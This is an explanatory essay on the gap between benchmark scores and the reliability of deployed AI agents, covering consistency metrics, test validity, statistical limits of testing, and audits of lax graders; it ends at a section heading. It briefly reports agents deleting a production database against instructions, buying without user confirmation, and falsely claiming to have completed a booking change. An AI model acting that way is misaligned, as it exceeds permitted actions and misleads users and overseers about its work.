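# Whether Better Benchmarks Can Make Deployed AI Agents Reliable

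## What benchmark scores measure and what deployment requires

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers, update insurance claims and handle IT support requests. Developers and buyers compare agents mostly by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The main score is usually accuracy, the share of tasks the agent completes, averaged over runs.

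Agents' accuracy on benchmarks has risen fast, but agents in real use keep failing in ways that their scores did little to predict. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding assistant that deleted a production database against instructions, and an agent that made a purchase without its user's confirmation. The reliability gap is the difference between the dependability that benchmark scores suggest and the dependability that people see in use. People who build and study agents disagree about whether better benchmarks can close this gap. Much of the disagreement is about what a score measures, which is easiest to see by following a single task.

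### One refund, from request to score

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund one of the two lamps in her order because it arrived broken. A language model on its own could only write her a reply. To act, it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold gives the model the customer's message, the shop's refund policy and functions for looking up an order, issuing a refund and closing a ticket. The model picks a function, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model sends a final answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, points out that a test of an agent is therefore always a test of the model and the scaffold together. A shop that uses the same model with its own scaffold has a different agent from the one the published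 score describes.

Turning the refund into a benchmark task requires a simulated shop. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 507 business tasks, 98 of them in retail. The simulated shop for the retail tasks has 22 small database tables, 33 tools and a 945-word policy. A second language model plays the customer. It opens with a fixed request and gives further facts, such as an order number, only when the agent asks for them. Every attempt starts from the same records, so changes made in one run can't affect the next.

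When the conversation ends, the grader takes over. A grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent completed the task. Here it is mostly a program that inspects the shop's records. For a partial refund it checks that the order is in the right state, that the refund exists, and that no unrelated customer or item has changed. Each check *c* returns 1 or 0, and the verdict is their product:

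*V* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ

An attempt that fails any check scores zero. The score does not depend on the steps the agent takes, so an agent gets the same credit whether it looks up the customer or the order first.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, an engineering account of an earlier round of the same benchmark, uses a hotel booking to explain why the benchmark grades the records instead of the conversation. A guest asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the reservation and replies that it has added the request, but the field in the booking is still empty, so the agent "confirmed work it never did". Anyone grading the transcript might pass the agent, and the guest would discover at check-in that the request was never added.

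The retail score is the average of 1,960 ones and zeros, from twenty attempts at each of the 98 retail tasks. That average leaves out much of the detail about how the agent failed. An attempt scores zero whether the agent never issued a refund or sent it to a stranger. A failed attempt also scores zero whether the agent fails that task every time or on one attempt in twenty.

### Capability and reliability

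Capability is whether an agent can do a task, while reliability is whether it will do so each time, under ordinary variation, with bounded harm when it fails. Engineers had the concept of reliability long before there were AI agents. An international standard defines reliability as an item's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions.

Rabanser and colleagues take their definition of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and car safety, and split it into four parts. For the lamp refund, consistency means that the same request gets the same result on Monday and Tuesday. Robustness means that the result stays the same if the message is worded differently or a payment tool times out. Predictability means that the agent reports lower confidence on the refunds it is about to get wrong, so that a person can step in. Safety, in their narrow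 sense, means that the agent's mistakes do tolerable damage, such as mislabelling a ticket rather than refunding the wrong customer's order. When they tested 15 models this way, they found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

An average score hides consistency most of all. For example, two agents can both average 60% on the same ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same six tasks and never solves the other four, while Agent B has a 60% chance of solving each one.

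Two further measures separate them. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If the agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*

and the benchmark figure is the average of these over all tasks. For Agent A, *p* is 1 on six tasks and 0 on four, so both measures stay at 60% however often it tries. For Agent B with five attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵, about 99%, and pass^5 is 0.6⁵, about 8%.

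| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |

Agent A is much easier to deploy. The shop can use a few repeated runs to find the four kinds of request it fails, send those to a person, and let the agent handle the rest. No subset of requests is safe to leave to Agent B, so somebody has to check every refund, which takes up much of the labour the agent was supposed to save. An inconsistent agent can also treat customers unfairly. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that, under identical conditions, approves a refund request three times out of five and denies it twice. Two customers with the same claim then get different answers, and the airline has a reputational problem and possibly a legal one.

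Agent A's advantage depends on someone being able to recognise the four kinds of request it fails on when they arrive. Knowing that such requests exist is not much help if they look just like the ones it can handle. Agent B is the better choice for work with a trustworthy check that is easy to run, such as a software test suite, because its owner can run the agent five times and keep the attempt that passes. Anthropic advises using pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k where users expect the same behaviour every time. Refunds belong in the second group because the money has already been sent by the second attempt.

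Real agents fall between A and B. Microsoft found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 had almost the same average success rate, 37.9% and 37.7%. In twenty attempts at each task, Kimi solved 84% of the tasks at least once, compared with 70% for Opus. But Opus solved 13.8% of the tasks on all twenty attempts, and Kimi only 3.2%.

The newer results of Li and colleagues cover 18 models and vary widely. Claude Opus 5 averages 66.5% and has a pass^20 of 47.5%. If its chance of success were 66.5% on every task, it would succeed in all twenty attempts on only about three tasks in ten thousand, so it is far closer to Agent A than to Agent B. For the same reason, raising a benchmark's overall score to the twentieth power does not give pass^20. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, averages 51.7% and solves 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, which puts it much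 closer to Agent B.

Consistency isn't good in itself, since an agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent. How much reliability a job needs also depends on whether a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues call it augmentation when someone does and automation when nobody does. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be good enough to assist a refunds clerk but not to replace one.

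### Validity: what a score can support

Even a perfect set of repeated runs would only describe the agent's behaviour in the simulated shop. Whether those results support a conclusion about a real shop is a question of validity, which psychologists and educational testers have debated for a century. Shepard (2016) gives the consensus definition from the American testing standards, that validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. By this definition, a benchmark's validity depends on what its scores are used to claim. The same score may be good evidence that one agent beats another at simulated refunds, but very weak evidence that it can issue refunds unattended at a real shop.

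*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) notes that companies use benchmark scores to justify deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance. It sets out three kinds of evidence that these uses need.

Content validity is how well a benchmark covers the tasks an agent is meant to do. Real refund requests involve gift cards, missed deadlines, messages that confuse two orders, and occasionally fraud. A benchmark limited to cases that a program can grade easily may leave out the ones that cause trouble. In engineering, a system's operational profile is the mix of tasks and conditions it meets in use, including how often each occurs. A benchmark of realistic tasks can still fail to match this profile if it has them in the wrong proportions.

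Criterion validity is how well a score agrees with an outside standard. For the shop, that standard might be the share of live refunds that an auditor later finds correct. If agents with higher benchmark scores also do better in the audit, deployers have some reason to trust the score. This is the evidence they would most like to have, but *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that benchmark builders rarely supply it.

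Convergent evidence shows that a score correlates with other measures of similar abilities. Agents that do well on refunds should also do well on a separate test of booking changes, since both require following a policy and updating the right record. Discriminant evidence shows that the score doesn't track something irrelevant, such as how polite the agents' messages sound. If refund scores do rise with politeness, the grader may be rewarding it.

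AI researchers have come late to the question of test validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test with low validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. NIST, the American standards agency, says in its 2026 draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge".

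### A target for developers, evidence for deployers

Benchmarks do two jobs, and a good deal of the argument about them comes from running the jobs together.

Developers use benchmarks as targets. They want tasks that current agents fail, because the failures show what to fix. Anthropic recommends starting such tests at a low pass rate and, once agents pass nearly everything, keeping the old tasks to catch regressions. Sierra followed a similar path with τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark it released in June 2024. Early agents completed fewer than half of its tasks, and only about a quarter when they had to succeed at the same task in all eight attempts. By 2026, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, frontier models routinely passed 80% on its airline, retail and telecom tasks, so Sierra added a harder banking domain with 698 documents to search. The best single-attempt score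 there rose from 25.5% in March 2026 to 37.4% some months later, and the best rate of passing four times out of four rose from 9.3% to 20.6%. The benchmark gave developers a target that included repeated success, but models improved at almost everything in these years, so it is unclear how much the benchmark contributed.

A deployer needs assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is dependable enough for a stated use. A test for this purpose needs to resemble the job, however easy it is. Five hundred ordinary refunds from a shop's own archive might be more useful to that shop than any public leaderboard, even if every leading agent passes nearly all of them and they are therefore useless as a target for improvement.

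When developers tune their agents towards a benchmark, the score may rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure, which makes it weaker evidence of that ability. Rabanser and colleagues, who propose metrics for reliability, warn that developers could optimise for these too without fixing the underlying failures.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* observes that coding benchmark scores increasingly inform decisions about which model to deploy, though the top models are often only a few percentage points apart. In the company's trials on Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores differed by 6 points between the setups with the most and least computing resources. A buyer who chooses a model for its three-point lead may therefore be relying on a difference in test resources rather than in the models.

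### Three positions on the gap

Some people think better benchmarks can close most of the gap between test scores and reliability in deployment. They attribute the gap to running each test once, with one wording, in one fixed environment. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that reliability testing fits naturally within automated benchmarks. An evaluator can repeat each task, reword the request, make tools fail on purpose, ask the agent how confident it is, and record how severe its violations are. Developers could then work to improve reliability scores as they did accuracy scores. The comment makes a narrower claim, proposing these tests as a complement to human oversight and monitoring. Better benchmarks may not close most of the gap if most failures in use come from situations that no benchmark builder thought to include.

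Others expect growing capability to close the gap. An agent that always succeeds is also consistent, and it can be certain of every answer and be right. Sierra's *Hyper-𝜏-bench* describes a reliable customer-service agent as "table stakes now", but Sierra helps companies launch such agents, and its own banking results make the claim look less settled. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list this as one way they could be wrong, because people might tolerate a random 1% of errors from an agent that is 99% accurate. They respond that high-stakes autonomous work needs somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. They acknowledge that a straight line through their own data reaches full reliability in three years, but they don't expect progress to follow that line.

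The remaining view is that assurance must rest largely on evidence from outside benchmarks. Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 deployment cases and conclude that evaluators should measure how a system affects its users over time. In one case, a hospital's sepsis alarm (a prediction model, not an agent) missed 67% of sepsis cases after strong internal validation. Anthropic relies heavily on benchmarks, but it also warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they do not match real usage. It recommends combining them with production monitoring, user feedback and regular reading of transcripts. However, live evidence comes too late to prevent the first errors. A shop that monitors its agent discovers a wrong refund only after paying it, so it still needs earlier evidence to justify letting the agent deal with customers.

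## Statistical theory: how much testing a low failure rate requires

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent before launch, and the agent gets every request right. How strongly this result suggests a low failure rate depends mostly on how many requests the shop tried.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the agent's true failure rate, meaning the share of requests it would get wrong in the long run. If the test requests are independent of one another, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is high, a clean record would be a fluke. The usual convention counts anything with less than a 5% chance as a fluke, so the highest failure rate that the shop cannot rule out is the *p* that solves

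(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. That leaves

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The last column of the table applies the bound to an agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day.

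| Tasks, all passed | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | about 11% | 11,000 |
| 165 | about 1.8% | 1,800 |
| 500 | about 0.6% | 600 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 10 |

These are normal sizes for a benchmark. The leaderboard data that Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* include 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, and the business benchmark of Li and colleagues has 507 tasks. An agent with a perfect score on 500 tasks may be nearly flawless, or it may still get 600 tasks wrong every day.

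To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, the shop needs 3/*n* to be 0.0001, so the agent has to complete 30,000 tasks without a failure. A single failure raises the number of tasks required to about 47,000. The agent also has to be much better than the claim to be likely to pass. An agent with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure. For a 90% chance, its failure rate has to be about one in 285,000.

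Showing that one agent's failure rate is below one in 10,000 would take about as many runs as the entire Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large public collection of agent results managed from Princeton. The leaderboard holds 29,923 runs across 54 models and nine benchmarks, and the full battery costs more than $47,000.

Running a small benchmark many times does not solve this problem. Twenty runs of 26 tasks make 520 trials, but the trials aren't independent, because an agent that can do a task once can often do it every time. Repeated runs show how consistent the agent is on those 26 tasks, but almost nothing about kinds of requests the tasks don't include. The grading also has to be close to perfect. If one task in a hundred is broken, a 30,000-task test produces about 300 false failures, compared with the three real ones it is meant to detect.

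Benchmarks of the usual size work well as targets for developers while agents fail often. With 500 tasks, an agent that scores 60% has a margin of error of about four points, which is small enough to show whether a change has raised the score to 70%. The same benchmarks have too few tasks for a deployer to determine whether failures are rare.

### Failure rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that may be required to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies tested in parallel would still need more than three centuries.

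Butler and Finelli argue that redundancy does not reduce the testing required, because nobody can simply assume that two programs fail independently. If they did, and each failed once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and measuring how often they do so, at rates this low, takes as much testing as before. The same problem arises when a second agent checks the first one's work. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model showed a strong tendency to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates how often both fail.

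Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came at the question from the other side, by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect next. If the observer starts with no particular view about the failure rate, the chance of getting through *m* more trials after *n* clean ones is about

*n* / (*n* + *m*)

So an agent that has passed every test has even odds of completing the same number of new tasks without a failure. For the agent that passed all 500 tests and handles 100,000 tasks a day, those odds cover only the next seven minutes or so of work.

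The best-known modern version concerns self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour, twelve and a half years. They concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before the public starts using the cars.

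How far this carries over to AI agents depends on how serious a failure would be. A shop that can tolerate one wrong refund in a thousand needs 3,000 trials without a failure, which is tedious but possible. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave 99.999% reliability as the upper end for high-stakes autonomous work, which requires 300,000 such trials.

One reply to these arguments is that the shop knows something about its agent before the first test. The payment system may refuse any refund larger than the original order, for instance. Suppose such evidence makes the shop 90% sure that the agent practically never makes a costly mistake, and suppose that if the shop is wrong, the agent makes one every thousand tasks. By Bayes' rule, 3,000 trials without a costly mistake cut the shop's doubt from 10% to about half a percent. But if a bad agent would instead make one every 10,000 tasks, the same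 trials only cut the doubt to 7.6%, because such an agent would probably pass them too. Littlewood and Strigini accepted the use of prior evidence but concluded that anyone who ends up very confident in a very low failure rate must have been quite confident to begin with. A benchmark can't do much to show whether that earlier confidence was justified.

Another approach is to start using an agent before proving that its failure rate is low. *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out the mathematics of starting with limited use and letting each period without failures justify a somewhat larger one. The formula above shows why this can work. If each stage adds only a tenth to all the tasks done so far, the chance of completing the next stage without a failure is about 91%, however long the record is. Early users bear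 some of the risk, so staged release is better suited to tasks where people can notice and repair mistakes, such as processing refunds, than to flying aircraft.

### When the test has the wrong mix of cases

Everything so far assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the real ones, meaning the benchmark matches the operational profile. Small mismatches can matter a great deal.

Take an agent that fails 1% of routine cases and 40% of unusual ones, such as a refund split across two gift cards. Unusual cases make up 5% of the benchmark, so the measured failure rate is

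0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%

In the shop's real work, unusual cases are 20% of the total, and the failure rate is

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 40% = 8.8%

Failures are three times as common as they were on the benchmark, even though the agent behaves the same way on each kind of case in both calculations and every grade is correct. Adding tasks in the benchmark's original proportions would only make the 2.95% estimate more precise.

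The remedy is to measure each kind of case separately and then weight the results by how often each kind occurs. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of an engineer checking an automatic grader on a workload of 950 routine items, 30 borderline ones and 20 defects. A sample of 100 in the same proportions contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Taking 40 items of each kind gives a usable figure for all three, provided the engineer reweights them afterwards.

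Weighting also changes the failure rate that a perfect score can rule out. If 5% of a 500-task benchmark is unusual cases, an agent with a perfect score has passed only 25 of them. At 95% confidence, its failure rate on unusual cases could still be as high as 11%. Because unusual cases make up a fifth of the real work, they alone could cause failures on 2.3% of all requests. The 0.6% bound that the rule of three gives for all 500 tasks is therefore nearly four times too low.

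A shop can estimate its own mix of requests from old tickets, which no public benchmark can do for it, but that mix changes. A recall of a faulty lamp could fill the queue for a week with requests that nobody thought to test. Pan and colleagues treat reliability evidence as valid only while the users, inputs and tools remain materially the same, and they want teams to retest whatever a change of model, prompt or tool affects. A team that updates its agent every month would have to collect much of its 30,000 clean trials again each time.

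### Long tasks

A refund takes a handful of steps, but a software task may take hundreds, so small error rates add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

Steps are hard to count, because one command can do the work of ten. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR times contractors on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human time. The agent's 50% time horizon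 is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the agent takes.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest explanation of these curves. In his model, an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute of human work is the same however far the agent has got. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon *T*₅₀ as its half-life:

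*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing Monday's and Tuesday's. The task length at which an agent succeeds with probability *q* is

*T*_q = *T*₅₀ × ln *q* / ln 0.5

In Ord's model, the horizon for 80% success is 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For 99% success it is about 1/69, and each further nine divides it by ten. An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of under two minutes. When Ord wrote, horizons were doubling every seven months, so agents would reach 99% success on a given task about four years after reaching 50%. Growing capability therefore closes the reliability gap in this model, but years later than the headline figures suggest.

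### Checking the model against 80% horizons

METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons, which allows a direct check of the half-life model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two figures were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, where the model predicts 0.32. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. But *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, which gives a ratio of 0.18. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper on the method, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones, while a constant hazard implies about three times. In all of these results the 80% horizon is shorter than predicted, so agents fail short tasks more often than the half-life would suggest.

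In February 2026, Ord replaced his constant-hazard model with a Weibull curve in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The curve has an extra parameter, *k*, that describes how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. *k* is about 0.6 for the agents METR tested and about 0.37 for humans.

The choice of curve makes little difference in the middle of the range but a large difference at 99%, as GPT-5's published figures alone show.

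| Curve | GPT-5's implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard, from the 50% figure alone | 2 minutes |
| Log-logistic (the kind METR fits), through the 50% and 80% figures | 29 seconds |
| Weibull, through the same two figures | 14 seconds |

When fitted to all the task results, the curves can differ by more than this. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic curve. He notes that both curves fit the data about equally well, and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

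METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A curve that assumes difficulty rises steadily with task length is therefore least trustworthy in roughly the range where many 99% horizons should lie.

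The strongest agents bring the opposite problem, a shortage of long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even on the constant-hazard model, the 99% horizon could be anything from five minutes to an hour. METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had human timings for only five of those. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added much longer tasks in November, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe that update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and say in the title that the capabilities "are getting harder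 to measure".

The trend in time horizons is better established than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size is tolerable for forecasting progress, but it makes the horizons a poor basis for deciding which tasks an agent may do alone.

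### Do agents correct their own errors?

The 37% figure assumes that any mistake is fatal, but an agent can sometimes recover. One that writes faulty code can run the tests, see them fail and fix the fault. If the agent in the 100-step example catches and fixes nine mistakes in ten, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% a step, and its chance of finishing rises from 37% to 90%. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and saw newer models adapt to their mistakes, whereas an older GPT-4 had tended to repeat them. The 37% figure is therefore too low for tasks where an agent can detect and undo its errors, but some errors, such as sending a refund to the wrong customer, are harder to undo.

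Steady self-correction of this kind lowers the hazard without changing how it varies during the task. A hazard that fell during a task would help further, because an agent that had got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second. Ord first suspected that humans have this advantage. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts 6% at twelve hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. He later concluded that agents have a weaker form of this advantage.

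But METR's curves can't show this, because they compare different tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same curve as a falling hazard. If an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the other half, it succeeds on 74% of ten-minute tasks. With a single constant hazard, it would then succeed on 17% of one-hour tasks, but it actually succeeds on 47%, because it still completes most of the tasks with the 10-hour half-life. Someone looking at the curve would wrongly think that the agent became less likely to fail as it worked.

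Tasks do seem to differ in this way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of them. GPT-5 is therefore much closer to Agent A than to Agent B in the earlier comparison. Random slips that build up minute by minute can explain only some of its failures.

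Zhao shows that repeated runs can supply some of the missing information. If the hazard within each task is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed on a task of length *t* equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task of length 2*t*. If the matching length is shorter than 2*t*, the hazard rises within tasks, and if it is longer, the hazard falls. On METR's newer data, this test found a clearly rising hazard for nine of ten leading models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. None of the main analyses found a clear sign of a falling hazard. The evidence that agents become steadier as they work is therefore weak, and the evidence that they become less steady is not much stronger.

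Even this method assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this assumption by giving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic. Each 24-step chain was also the first half of a 48-step chain. In 800 runs at each length, the model got the first 24 steps right 697 times when the chain stopped there and 573 times when it continued. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop between 48 and 96 steps. In both models, longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. When Zhao gave Qwen the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to the short-task level.

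Arithmetic chains are very different from real agent work, and both models are small by current standards. Still, the result is evidence against estimating an agent's error rate on long tasks by extrapolating from short ones. The 99% success rate in 0.99¹⁰⁰ may itself fall as the task gets longer. A deployer who needs an agent for day-long jobs therefore has to test it on day-long jobs, which are the most expensive trials to run 30,000 times.

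### Rankings that depend on the scaffold

Buyers often ask which agent is better, which is an easier question than how often an agent fails. A benchmark can answer it with far fewer tasks, provided the buyer is clear about what the benchmark ranks.

In October 2026, Hardy and colleagues used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that splits the variation in scores into its sources, to study how far a ranking would stay the same if the test conditions changed. Their measure runs from 0, when the differences in score are all noise, to 1, when they all reflect lasting differences. It describes the reliability of a ranking, which is separate from the reliability of any agent in it.

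For each of the nine benchmarks on the Princeton leaderboard, they estimated reliability in two ways. When they ranked complete agents, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. When they ranked the models alone, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. Both estimates use the same scores, but the first treats a model's advantage in one scaffold as part of what the buyer wants to know, while the second treats it as noise.

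More tasks do little to help, and the formula for ranking models shows why:

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *I*/*n*ₜ + *A*/*n*ₐ + *E*/(*n*ₜ*n*ₐ))

Here *M* is the variance due to lasting differences between models, *I* the variance from models suiting particular tasks, *A* the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and *E* the remaining variance. The benchmark has *n*ₜ tasks and *n*ₐ scaffolds. As the number of tasks grows, the terms divided by *n*ₜ approach zero, but *A*/*n*ₐ does not change. Hardy and colleagues calculate that infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

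Scaffolds also affect which tasks an agent can do. In the pooled data, success on individual tasks probably varied more with the scaffold than with the model, even when two scaffolds had the same total score. A team that changes scaffolds could therefore keep the same average score but see failures on different tasks.

Each of the nine benchmarks has only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates for single benchmarks are rough. For Online-Mind2Web, the central estimate of agreement between two scaffolds' rankings is 0.151, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.577. Low agreement can also mean that the models are nearly equal, in which case no test would rank them reliably.

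The high figures apply to a company that buys a finished agent, and a leaderboard that includes that exact agent is decent evidence that it outperforms its rivals on the benchmark's tasks. A company that puts the top-ranked model in its own scaffold is relying on the low figures, and would do better to try several models in that scaffold. Neither kind of ranking gives a failure rate, since the best of ten agents may still fail too often to use. Hardy and colleagues also found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

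Developers and buyers who want a general ranking of models can spend the same money better by drawing tasks from more benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the ranking's reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would be enough for 0.71, at a cost of $8,144. If an agent passed all 126 of those tasks, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 2.4% under the rule of three.

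## Audits of benchmarks: whether tasks and graders support the scores

In the calculations so far, a pass meant that the agent had done the task, and a fail meant that it hadn't. Auditors check whether this is true, and in 2026 they found broken tasks or faulty graders in nearly every well-known agent benchmark they examined.

### How an audit works

An auditor first checks the instructions, files and tools the agent receives. A competent person should be able to tell from these what counts as success, and the task should be possible in that environment. The auditor then examines the grader, and finally the logs of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. From the logs, the auditor may find that an agent passed by copying the answer or failed because a website was down.

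*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests graders on attempts already known to be right or wrong, because reading a grader's code is rarely enough to find its mistakes. For the lamp refund, the grader has to pass a correct refund, even one with a harmless extra step such as looking up the order twice. It has to fail an attempt that does nothing, as well as a near miss such as refunding both lamps.

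They tried this on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, a later version of Sierra's customer-service benchmark. On 89 tasks, the grader graded every attempt correctly. On another 33, it accepted at least one near miss, and on average it caught only 53% of the near misses for those tasks. The remaining 24 were airline tasks whose correct solution changes nothing in the database, as when an agent should refuse a request. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, and it got full marks on 23 of these tasks.

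Graders for more specialised work can be just as lax. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, one grader checks a data-processing job by comparing five totals, so it gives full marks even if the agent assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". Language models used as graders can also be inconsistent. The model that grades MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, gave different verdicts on 72 of 500 tasks when Zhang and colleagues had it grade the same answer twice.

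Errors in the two directions can cancel out in the average. Let *p* be the share of attempts that the agent really completes, *r* the share of correct attempts that the grader rejects, and *a* the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. Then

score = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Suppose an agent completes 60% of tasks correctly (*p*), and the grader rejects 10% of correct results (*r*) and accepts 15% of incorrect ones (*a*). The score is 54% + 6% = 60%, which equals the true success rate, but 12 of every 100 verdicts are wrong. A developer who reads the failed runs to decide what to fix will spend some of that time on faults that don't exist.

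False passes are a greater risk to deployers than false failures. If an agent has no recorded failures in 500 tasks, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.6%, but this only covers failures that the grader catches. If the grader catches 53% of them, the bound rises to about 1.1%. If a grader gives full marks for doing nothing, passing is no evidence that the agent can do the task.

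### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

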